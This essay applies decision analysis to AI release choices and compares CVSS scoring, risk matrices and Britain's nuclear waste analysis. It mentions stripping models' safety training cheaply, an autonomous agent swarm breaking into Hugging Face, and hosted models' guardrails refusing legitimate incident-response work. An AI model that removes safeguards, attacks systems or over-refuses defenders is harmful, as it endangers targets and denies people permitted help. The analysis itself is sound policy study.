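# Decision analysis for AI release choices: weighing irreversible spread against the power to correct

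## Release choices for AI models and the values they set against each other

After training an AI model, a company has to decide who may use it and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, serve it to customers over the internet, give it first to a few chosen organisations, or put the model itself online for anyone to copy. Decision analysis is a family of methods for choices like this release decision, in which the results are uncertain and the things people care about conflict.

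A developer releasing a model mostly decides whether to publish or keep back a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The model turns an input into an output through a very long chain of arithmetic, and the weights set how much each part of the input counts. Training is the expensive process that finds these numbers, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats them as a record of what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the company's help. They can also change its behaviour through fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples that adjusts the weights.

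An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data.

### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places model releases from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and today's options still fit on it.

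At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. Google's image generator Imagen was closed when Solaiman wrote, and the public knew it existed but could not try it. With hosted access, as with ChatGPT, the model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The provider can monitor how people use the model, and can change or withdraw it.

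Access for selected users is usually hosted access limited to those the developer approves. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws. Defender-first access is an arrangement in which the selected users are defenders and the public gets the model later.

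Staged release is more a schedule for granting access than a kind of access. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described it as releasing research papers first, then an API, and finally the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai used a short staged release for its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company withheld the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime.

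A developer can publish a model with more or fewer safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, leave hazardous material out of the training data, and attach conditions to the licence. The GLM-5.3 licence requires a Z.ai security review for some companies that sell access to the model and exceed a revenue threshold, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Forkast reports that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

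The difference between these two forms is smaller than it appears. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. That seems right, because most safeguards then depend on the goodwill of whoever holds a copy. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues recount that they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Refusal training is no more reliable. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite an experiment that removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Filtering the training data is more durable, since fine-tuning cannot simply reactivate what a model never learned. But users can still supply the missing information through search or other tools, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues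 (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.ai, which publishes open weights itself, wrote that framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

### Six concerns

Irreversible spread is the copying of a model's weights to the point where no one can recall them. A leak can cause it without the developer deciding to release the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days into the hosted period. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. Tse and colleagues count this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem.

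Correctability is the developer's power to fix, restrict or withdraw a model after release. A host can limit how fast people use the model, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down. Toh and Jain illustrate the value of this power with a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the provider's own fine-tuning service. A provider can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, but the developer can do neither when someone does the same to downloaded weights.

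The third concern is attackers' access, the capability that a release gives to people who intend harm. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Individual skill matters less than one might expect. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources, and point out that one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Hardware still keeps some people out. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that the processors for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost $200,000 or more, although renting computers is often easier.

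Defenders' access is the capability that a release gives to the people who protect systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the site where developers usually publish open models, found that a swarm of autonomous AI agents had broken into its network, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the staff first tried to analyze the log with hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

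The episode shows that a safeguard against attackers can also restrict defenders, and that an attacker may not be subject to it at all. It is not a clear win for openness, however. The intruder ran on OpenAI's models, one of them not yet released, so closed weights had not prevented the attack. Hugging Face, which has a business reason to favour open models, added that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted ones.

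Sovereignty is a state's or organisation's freedom to keep using and governing a model without another party's permission. A health ministry that may not share patient records with a foreign company can run an open model on its own servers; the OECD's *AI openness* names health care and national security as sectors where this matters. The owner of a local copy can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, but having that copy does not guarantee access to the model's successor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model after hosted American models had failed it. The model's developer, Z.ai, could not switch that copy off, but Hugging Face would again need someone willing to publish the next, better model.

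Repairability, the last of the six, is users' power to inspect, change and fix the copy they run. Disputes over it predate AI. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma describe how companies that sold software without its source code kept control over who could fix bugs or add features. With open weights, a team can fine-tune a model on its own language if the developer neglected it.

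Correctability is the developer's ability to fix a model after release, and repairability is the user's. Publishing the weights reduces correctability and increases repairability. If a model is hosted, the developer can fix a flaw once for everybody, but a user who notices it first can only report it and wait. If the weights are public, that user can try to fix her own copy at once, but the developer's fix reaches only those who install it, and Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that users will. Users may also cause damage while making repairs, since researchers have found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. The access that lets users repair a model also lets attackers remove its safety training, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to allow the first while preventing the second.

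### The parts of a decision

A decision analysis has four parts. The options are the actions the decision-maker can take. The uncertain outcomes are what might follow from each option, with an estimate of how likely they are. The criteria are the things the decision-maker cares about, each with a scale for scoring every option. The preferences are the rates at which the decision-maker would trade one criterion for another.

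For example, in mid-August Z.ai could have published the weights of GLM-5.3 at once, waited two weeks, or kept the model hosted permanently without releasing them. During a delay, its partners might have found many flaws or few, a rival might have published an equally strong model, or the weights might have leaked. Z.ai could not fully foresee even the model's abilities. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The criteria could have been the six concerns above, perhaps with revenue added. The preferences would have had to specify, among other things, how much extra protection would justify making everyone with a good use for the weights wait two weeks.

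In its simplest form the calculation is an average over what might happen:

V(a) = Σ p(s | a) × v(a, s)

Here *a* is an option and *s* is a possible outcome. The term p(s | a) is the probability of *s* if the decision-maker chooses *a*, and v(a, s) is how good or bad that result would be across all criteria. The sum runs over every *s*, and the option with the highest V is the best one.

The formula is useful mainly because it separates two kinds of question. How many attackers would be able to do something they cannot do today is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer, and belongs in p. How much additional defence would make up for those attackers belongs in v, and no test of the model will settle it. In an invented case, two officials agree that publishing a model would equip 10 more criminal groups and let 400 more hospitals run their own defences. One official wants at least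 50 protected hospitals for every newly equipped group, or 500 in total, so she votes to withhold the model. Her colleague wants only 20 per group, or 200 in total, so he votes to publish it.

Actual disputes are rarely about values alone. Tse and colleagues observe that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model because of their risk tolerance, their ecosystem and the release mechanism under consideration. Of these, only risk tolerance is a matter of value. The ecosystem is a fact about a place, and a different release mechanism is a different option. The OECD points out that marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, can also vary between countries and sectors. Two governments with identical values may therefore be right to choose differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment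 by more than 100 experts, also separates facts from values, offering a common scientific foundation and leaving policymakers to act on "their community's unique values and needs".

Values also affect the analysis earlier than people tend to notice, through the choice of what to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to Guide 51, the safety standard, which is reasonable where lives are at stake. An analyst who starts with that definition can still count the hospitals' gain as harm avoided, but will struggle to include sovereignty or scientific research. The choice of definition therefore settles a good part of the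 argument over open weights before anything is measured.

### Who decides

Developers mostly decide for themselves how to release their models, as Solaiman found in 2023. Two years later, Özcan and colleagues still saw no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Governments can set thresholds in law. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Toh and Jain would prefer to give the task to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, because developers' own assessments lack outside verification and legislation is slow and coarse. This would remove the conflict of interest, but an institute would still have to make value judgements on the public's behalf.

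Adopters, such as hospitals, cloud companies and ministries, also choose which model to build on and whether to install a fix. After its break-in, Hugging Face advised adopters to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Adopters' choices matter most once the weights are public, because the developer then has few choices left to make.

An analysis has to name whose preferences it uses, because a developer will count revenue and a government that relies on foreign models will count sovereignty. The people an attack would harm may have no part in either calculation.

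Eight cases examine these difficulties, two of them from outside AI release. The scoring of software flaws shows what goes wrong when people act on a single number, and Britain's choice of how to dispose of its nuclear waste shows multi-criteria analysis in full, including the weighting of criteria. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, illustrates the value of waiting before an irreversible step, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 illustrate the risk that a release adds. Claude Mythos Preview shows what defender-first access can achieve. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how recall affects people who depend on a model. The case of Kimi K3, which was at the centre of the dispute over open weights that July, considers who is delayed when a model is withheld. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra introduce vetoes, which are limits that no benefit may offset. A final, invented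 release decision applies the methods with numbers.

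## Scoring software flaws: why one number is a poor guide to action

Organisations that run software face a smaller version of the release problem. They learn of more flaws than their staff can fix, and have to decide which to fix first. Many set the order using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates severity from 0 to 10. Experts have spent two decades refining it, but organisations still misuse it, mostly by treating the score as a decision.

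### How CVSS builds a score

An analyst begins with eight base metrics, which describe features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations. Four cover the difficulty of an attack: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to help, say by opening a file. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data or commands) and availability. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

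Each answer stands for a fixed number. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays inside the component, the formula is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × D × X × P × U

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. D, X, P and U stand for distance, complexity, privileges and user help, and they shrink as the attack gets harder. The analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw that does no damage scores 0.

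CVE-2018-14781 is a flaw in Medtronic insulin pumps that lets a nearby attacker record the radio signals from the pump's remote control and replay them to make the pump deliver an unwanted dose of insulin. The formula assigns the attack 0.62 for requiring radio range, 0.44 for being complex, and 0.85 each for needing no account and no help from the patient. The damage is to integrity alone, at the highest level (0.56). These values give 3.60 for impact and 1.62 for exploitability, and the total of 5.22 rounds up to 5.3, or "Medium". A garage door with the same weakness would also score 5.3, because the formula does not account for the altered command being a dose of insulin.

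CVSS has two further groups of metrics that could make up for this. The temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether working attack code exists, and the environmental metrics adjust the score to a particular organisation. Both are optional and take work, whereas public databases supply the base score for free, so most organisations use only the base score.

### How severity became risk

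The confusion goes back to the standard's purpose. Software vendors and security companies used to score flaws by proprietary methods. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, presented a common score as a way to find the flaws that "pose the greatest risk". In 2007 the payment card industry built the score into its rules, requiring merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, whatever the system did.

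The best-known objection came from people who had helped to develop CVSS. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles reports of software flaws and connects the people who find them with the companies that have to fix them. Art Manion, who managed its vulnerability analysis and contributed to CVSS, argued in a 2017 talk, *Desperately Seeking Severity*, that people looking for information to support risk decisions had found numerical severity ratings instead. In a 2018 paper quoted by Security Intelligence, CERT/CC argued that CVSS measures technical severity, while people want to know the risk to themselves, or "how quickly they should respond". According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, the centre's researchers thought that too many organisations treated the base score as a measure of their own risk.

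SecurityWeek reports that researchers found a flaw in a medical device that could let an attacker change the dosage and kill a patient, yet the flaw scored only 5.8. The researchers blamed the scoring, while device manufacturers argued that a flaw with such a low score might not need an expedited fix. SecurityWeek thought both sides were wrong, because the score had never measured risk to patients.

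CERT/CC also had technical objections, which *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) brings together. Nobody had justified the scoring formula with argument or data, and a high score did not predict which flaws attackers would use. The standard's designers intended scores to be accurate to within half a point. Even at that accuracy, a flaw scored 8.9, just below the "Critical" threshold, has roughly a 40% chance of belonging above it. In practice, analysts' errors run to between 1.5 and 2.5 points, enough to cover the whole "Medium" band. When other researchers asked 59 CVSS users to rate the same flaws a second time, 68% of the users gave different severity ratings.

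### A tree that ends in an action

As a replacement, CERT/CC proposes Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) introduced. The analyst answers a few questions in words and follows a decision tree to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means dropping other work. A company that writes the fix uses a different tree from an organisation that installs it.

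Spring and colleagues apply the first version of the tree to the insulin-pump flaw for an imaginary hospital that gives the pumps to its patients.

1. Are attackers using the flaw? The analyst finds no reports of attacks and no ready-made attack code. But recording and replaying a signal is a standard technique, and free tools exist for it, so the answer is "proof of concept".
2. How exposed are the pumps? An attacker nearly always has to be physically close, so exposure is "small". Spring and colleagues admit that a poorly secured phone app could change this answer.
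3. What happens to the hospital's work? One essential function fails, that of providing devices that do no harm, while surgery and emergency care carry on.
4. What happens to people? A severe insulin error can kill within hours, though emergency treatment can probably prevent it. That makes the flaw "hazardous". If the hospital could not tell that its pumps were misbehaving, it might be "catastrophic".

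The branch ends at "out-of-cycle", so the hospital should act ahead of its usual updates. In the same trial, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8 was rated only "scheduled" for both its supplier and its users. Another, with the maximum score of 10.0, required immediate work by the supplier and out-of-cycle work by users.

The second version of SSVC adds a question about how much an attacker gains for their effort, and combines the effects on people and on the organisation. Spring and colleagues did not repeat the pump example with it, but readers can apply the earlier answers to the new version. The attack is laborious because the attacker has to approach patients one at a time. On the new trees, the manufacturer should still produce a fix out-of-cycle, but the hospital may now wait for scheduled maintenance. That division of labour is defensible, but it is a little disturbing that the hospital's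 answer changed between versions when the pump was the same.

A decision tree contains value judgements, just as a formula does. They are in the labels at the ends of the branches, which Spring and colleagues encourage each organisation to change to suit its own tolerance of risk. A hospital director who disagrees with a label can point to the exact combination of answers where she would act sooner, whereas with CVSS she would have to argue about whether 6.42 is the right constant.

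Analysts using SSVC still judge flaws inconsistently. In the trial, six people, five of whom had helped develop the method, rated nine flaws. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they agreed much more on whether attackers were using a flaw (0.81) than on its effect on safety (0.12). The two figures are hard to compare because the safety question had more possible answers, and Spring and colleagues partly blame thin descriptions of the scenarios for the disagreement.

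The available scoring systems also disagree with one another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them, including CVSS and SSVC, and found that their different aims and methods often led to inconsistent priorities.

### The case for CVSS

A shared score is very useful. Replying to Dave Aitel's mailing-list post *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), Konrads Smelkovs pointed out that CVSS had let the industry quickly separate flaws that could wait for the next update from those that needed an emergency fix. Bruce (2019), a member of Intel's product security team writing in a personal capacity, replied that misuse of the score was a failure of basic vulnerability management, not of CVSS. According to Security Intelligence, IBM's security testers wanted a system with more context about risk, but noted that CVSS was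 never meant to measure the risk to a particular organisation.

The standard's defenders are right about its purpose. A supplier and a thousand customers can all refer to one base score, which they could not do if each customer had its own verdict of "scheduled" or "defer". SSVC also needs information about safety and essential functions that some organisations cannot supply, as Spring and colleagues concede. But an industry rule uses 4.0 as a pass mark, so the misuse of scores is hardly surprising.

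Keeping the answers beside the score solves part of the problem, because the formula reduces 2,592 possible combinations of answers on the eight base metrics to at most 101 scores. CERT/CC later called CVSS version 4.0 a significant improvement, but still found the vector, the line of text that lists the separate answers, more useful than the score.

### What any single risk score loses

Any single risk score would omit some of what CVSS leaves out. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000, and another is certain to cause a loss of 10 that its owner can repair. Multiplying probability by loss gives both a score of 10 (0.01 × 1,000 and 1 × 10), even though only the second loss can be repaired.

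Few people would treat the two hazards alike. If the owner can recover 8 of the 10 within a year, the lasting loss from the second hazard is only 2, whereas none of the 1,000 is recoverable. The difference grows with repetition. An owner who accepts the second hazard 100 times loses 1,000 before repairs, but in small instalments, and can stop after any of them. If the owner accepts the first hazard 100 times instead, and the risks are independent, the chance of suffering the permanent loss at least once is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and stopping afterwards recovers nothing.

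CERT/CC faces this asymmetry when it decides whether to publish the details of a flaw. Spring and colleagues note that the centre cannot revoke a decision to publish, because others will archive or remember the information, but if it decides not to publish, it can still publish later. A developer deciding whether to publish model weights is in the same position.

A single score can account for permanence by giving a permanent loss a larger number. If permanence makes the loss five times as bad, its value becomes 5,000 and the score becomes 50. But somebody has to choose the factor of five first, and a reader who sees only the 50 cannot tell whether it reflects a likely loss or a judgement about permanence. CVSS scores also depend on choices that the reader cannot see. The base formula treats serious damage to confidentiality and to integrity as equal, so a leaked medical record counts as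 much as a falsified dose.

The score also leaves out who is harmed. Ten units of harm may fall on shareholders who chose the risk and profit from it, or on patients who had no say. The score leaves out benefits too. Installing a fix can break a working system, and Spring and colleagues acknowledge that SSVC does not yet weigh this risk against the risk of leaving the flaw unfixed.

Above all, a hazard's score does not show what anyone can do about it. The certain loss of 10 and the 1% chance of the permanent loss both score 10. Suppose that spending 3 would prevent the certain loss entirely, but would lower the chance of the permanent loss only from 1% to 0.9%, reducing the expected loss by 1. Only the first purchase would be worth the cost. If there were a cheap way to eliminate the permanent risk, the advice would be reversed.

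These objections don't apply to all numerical scoring. An additive value model, like the kind Britain used for its nuclear waste, also produces a single number, but it does so for each option, using weights that the decision-makers have stated.

### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a formula. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and the colour of each cell shows how urgent a risk is. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed such grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

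His most striking result concerns hazards that do less harm the more likely they are. Suppose a grid splits likelihood and loss, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at the halfway point. Hazards low on both are green, and hazards high on one are yellow. In one group of hazards, likelihood and loss always add up to 0.75. A hazard in this group with a likelihood of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is green and has an expected loss of 0.14. Another, with a likelihood of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05, is yellow and has an expected loss of only 0.035. Every green hazard in the group has an expected loss above 0.125, and every yellow one has an expected loss below it. Anyone who uses the colours to pick the worse of a green and a yellow hazard from this group will therefore always be wrong, whereas picking at random would be right half the time.

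The blog Eight to Late (2009), in its explanation of Cox's work, points out that such negative correlations between frequency and severity are quite common. Many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones, and misuse of AI is probably one of them, ranging from fraud to mass-casualty attacks.

Talbot, a risk practitioner, objects that Cox's results concern badly designed matrices. That is partly fair, because better design helps. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, describes a version whose cells grow with the risk, a design Britain used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used this version answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, which is not far above the 9 that guessing between two risks would produce. Badly designed matrices are also common. A review in the oil-industry journal JPT found that most of the papers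 it examined had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Matrices do have a proper use as a screening tool, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes as helping staff decide which issues to treat first and which to drop. The document allows one matrix to cover injuries, environmental damage and financial losses only if the user can express them all in common terms, such as money. If money is used, someone has to put a price on an injury, and the matrix's colours will not show that price.

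### What a tier can do for an AI release

AI developers also reduce complicated evidence to a level. By 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that the frameworks tend to concentrate on predefined dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. They recommend an if-then rule. If a model reaches a set level on a measure of danger, the company's safeguards must reach a matching level. If they cannot, the company pauses development or deployment.

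A long series of tests thus produces a yes-or-no result on whether the model has crossed a line. Like a CVSS base score, this result does not account for where people will use the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on how users prompt it, which tools they connect and what other systems surround it.

That is good enough for starting a review. The developer can set the threshold before anyone has a financial stake in a particular model, and staff can apply it quickly. An unnecessary review wastes some time, but a missed danger may do much more harm, so it makes sense to set the threshold low. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins for a similar reason, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

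Developers cannot use the same tier to decide how to release the model, because the tier describes the model and not the release. If a model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks, its tier is the same whether the developer withholds it or publishes its weights, so the tier cannot rank those options.

The developer could instead give each option its own risk score. If the score counts only the harm a release might cause, withholding always scores best, even when defenders badly need the model. If it also counts the harm that defenders would have prevented, somebody still has to make the judgements the score was meant to replace, such as how much prevented harm makes up for new harm, and how much worse a permanent loss is than one the developer can correct.

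Attackers complicate scoring further because they respond to the developer's choice. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that conventional risk estimates, which engineers developed for machines, are generally unjustified for terrorism. Terrorists look for information and study different attacks before they choose one. Criminals can likewise compare AI models and use whichever is easiest to obtain. The probability of an attack therefore depends on which option the developer picks, so nobody can assign it beforehand as a fixed property of the model.

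In practice the companies' frameworks left much of this open. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe". Most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But it lets someone weigh harms against benefits after a model crosses a threshold without having to say how much weight each gets.

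In their own study, Stelling and colleagues also condense 65 weighted criteria into one percentage for each company, from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. These percentages rate what companies have written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and would be a poor basis for choosing a supplier. But the study also includes all 780 separate scores and the reasons for them, so a reader who cares mainly about independent oversight, for example, can look at those scores and ignore the total.

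A threshold can also rule out an option. If the provider must be able to cut off an abusive customer, the developer can't publish the weights, as in the later case of OpenAI's Astra models. The developer would still have to choose between withholding the model, hosting it for everyone and giving it to defenders first.

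## Disposing of Britain's nuclear waste: multi-criteria analysis step by step

In 2003 the British government asked a new committee what to do with the country's most dangerous radioactive waste. The total, including waste that existing nuclear activities had yet to produce, was about 478,000 cubic metres, or five times the volume of London's Royal Albert Hall. Earlier plans had failed for three decades, mostly because of protest.

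The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management had to choose mainly between storing waste and burying it. Later generations can change their minds about stored waste, but until they do, somebody has to guard it, and repair and eventually replace the building. Waste sealed deep in rock needs no guards but is very hard to retrieve. Developers of AI models face a similar choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

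The committee used multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores every option on each criterion and then combines the scores using weights. Its final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (CoRWM, 2006), sets out the scores, the weights and the arguments over both, so readers can follow the whole method.

### Options and criteria

The committee cut a long list down to 14 options. Six would store the waste above or below ground, at existing sites or a central one, with more or less protection. Geological disposal would put the waste in a mined repository and seal it early, while phased geological disposal would keep the same kind of repository open for up to 300 years. Another option was to bury the waste in deep boreholes. The remaining five were forms of shallow burial for debris from dismantled reactors.

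The committee organised its criteria in a "value tree", a list of broad concerns that branch into narrower ones. It began with published studies and revised the tree after consulting the public, interest groups and specialists. The final tree had 11 headline criteria and 27 sub-criteria. One criterion, flexibility, was the extent to which an option would "allow for future choice and respond to unforeseen or changed circumstances". Another, the burden on future generations, covered the costs, managerial work, radiation doses to workers and environmental damage that an option would pass on. The argument centred on these two criteria because options that keep choices open for future generations usually also leave them work to do.

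A criterion is useful only if somebody can score every option on it. The committee dropped "blight" because it depended too much on the site, and no site had been chosen yet.

Another danger is double counting, which means crediting the same advantage under two criteria. The committee checked for it in a trial run and was satisfied, though it accepted that some factors appeared more than once. Workers' radiation doses, for example, came under both worker safety and the burden on future generations. This is defensible because the first criterion concerns how much radiation workers receive and the second how much of the exposure falls on later generations. But an option that spares future workers still gains twice, and whoever sets the weights has to take that into account.

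### Scoring the options

In the first workshops, 69 specialists drew up a scoring scheme for each sub-criterion. Specialists then scored the options from 1 to 9, where 9 was best, and recorded their reasons. Many analysts prefer a scale from 0 to 100. Subtracting 1 from a score and multiplying by 12.5 converts it to that scale, so a 5 becomes 50.

To build a 0–100 scale, an analyst usually gives 0 to the worst option on that criterion and 100 to the best. If the most expensive option costs £25 billion and the cheapest £5 billion, a straight-line scale gives 75 to one that costs £10 billion. A score of 0 means that the option is the worst of those under consideration, not that it is worthless. Equal differences in score must represent equal differences in value to the decision-maker, so going from 0 to 50 has to be worth as much as going from 50 to 100.

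A straight line will often fail that test because the first improvements are worth more than later ones. The US Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) therefore allows curves, for instance where extra performance is worth less once a site is satisfactory.

CoRWM asked specialists to score the options because it treated an option's performance as a matter of expertise. It wanted a range of opinion in each workshop, but fewer environmental groups took part than it had hoped, especially in the safety workshop. CoRWM admits that this may have made the specialists agree more than they otherwise would have. It published the scores for comment and later tested alternatives that critics preferred.

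### When it is legitimate to add

The additive value model combines the scores in one line:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the score of option *a* on criterion *i*, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. For a short example with invented scores, suppose there are only two criteria, flexibility and everything else. Storage scores 85 on flexibility and 45 on the rest, while disposal scores 20 and 80. The committee gave flexibility a weight of 16%, which leaves 84%:

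V(storage) = 0.16 × 85 + 0.84 × 45 = 51.4

V(disposal) = 0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 80 = 70.4

This arithmetic describes a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy a condition called preferential independence, which means that the rate at which the person would trade one criterion for another does not depend on the levels of the remaining criteria. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), one of the books whose procedures the US Department of Energy followed. If there are at least three criteria and their scales vary smoothly, preferences that meet the condition fit an additive model.

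Fixed weights can't describe every preference. Suppose a government would pay £2 billion to keep its waste retrievable if it had doubts about the rock, but only £100 million if it trusted the rock. The amount it would pay for flexibility then depends on long-term safety.

The committee's trial run used a simpler test: whether people could score each criterion without looking at the scores on the others. This test would not have caught the problem in the example, because the government can say how retrievable the waste is without thinking about the rock. Burden and safety may fail even this simpler test. CoRWM later observed that giving disposal a high score on burden in effect means being confident of its long-term safety. Someone who expects the repository to leak will give it a low score on both.

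An analyst who finds such a dependence can redefine the criteria until it disappears or use a more complicated formula, as the Department of Energy advises.

The condition is stricter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one coin toss gives either 100 on both safety and environment or 0 on both. A second toss decides which of the two gets 100 and which gets 0. With equal weights, an additive model gives each gamble an average score of 50. Someone who badly wants to avoid failing on both will prefer the second gamble, so an additive model does not represent their preferences.

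### Why "safety matters more than cost" means nothing by itself

Analysts need to know how much the options differ in safety and cost before they can weight the two, even though most people would agree that safety matters more.

Suppose the options for a store would lead to between 10 and 11 deaths and cost between £5 billion and £25 billion. Spending the extra £20 billion on hospitals would surely save more than one life, so even someone who cares only about lives should give cost the larger weight. If the options instead ranged from 10 deaths to 500, and from £5.0 billion to £5.1 billion, the same person, with the same values, should give nearly all the weight to safety.

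Swing weighting deals with this by asking about the whole move from worst to best:

1. Imagine an option that is at the worst level on every criterion.
2. Choose the one criterion you would most like to raise to its best level, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Compare every other swing with it. One that is half as valuable gets 50 points.
4. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

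Hiview, the committee's software, does the fourth step automatically. In an example about shampoo, Catalyze's *Mathematics of Hiview and Equity* converts 60 points for one criterion and 120 for another into one third and two thirds.

The weights are valid only for the ranges people had in mind when they set them. If a new option costs £45 billion, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options doubles from £20 billion to £40 billion, and the weight on cost has to double relative to the other weights. If the analyst leaves it unchanged, each pound counts half as much as people intended.

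Asking people to divide 100 points by importance is easier, but the Department of Energy warns that the answers are likely to be inaccurate. It prefers looking for pairs of outcomes that a person finds equally good. For example, if a person values the full swing on cost as much as a move from 0 to 40 on safety, the weight on cost must be 0.4 times the weight on safety. With only those two criteria, the weights are 29% for cost and 71% for safety. A related technique, even swaps, appears in the final worked decision.

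### Who set the weights

The committee's members set the weights themselves at a public meeting in Brighton in March 2006. They weighted the sub-criteria first, then combined them under the headings. The result implies that if the swing on security was worth 100 points, the swing on flexibility was worth about 69 and the swing on amenity (such as noise and traffic) about 7.

The members took advice from the public through some 568 groups across the country that used a discussion guide, a project involving 1,305 pupils at 15 schools, four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people, and meetings with interest groups and people from around nuclear sites. The discussion groups picked the four most important criteria and the two least important, and the pupils ranked the criteria, but neither of these exercises, the two largest, asked about swings. The citizens' panels did better because they considered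 how far apart the best and worst options were on each criterion before judging how much the difference mattered.

Weights can also depend on how the analyst draws the tree of criteria. Suppose safety and cost each have a weight of 50%. The analyst then splits safety into workers, residents and transport accidents, and asks people to reassign the weights. If they give 25% to each of the four items, safety has risen to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. People tend to give a criterion more total weight once it is split into parts. A sensible check is to also weigh the whole criterion against the others, then divide that weight among its parts.

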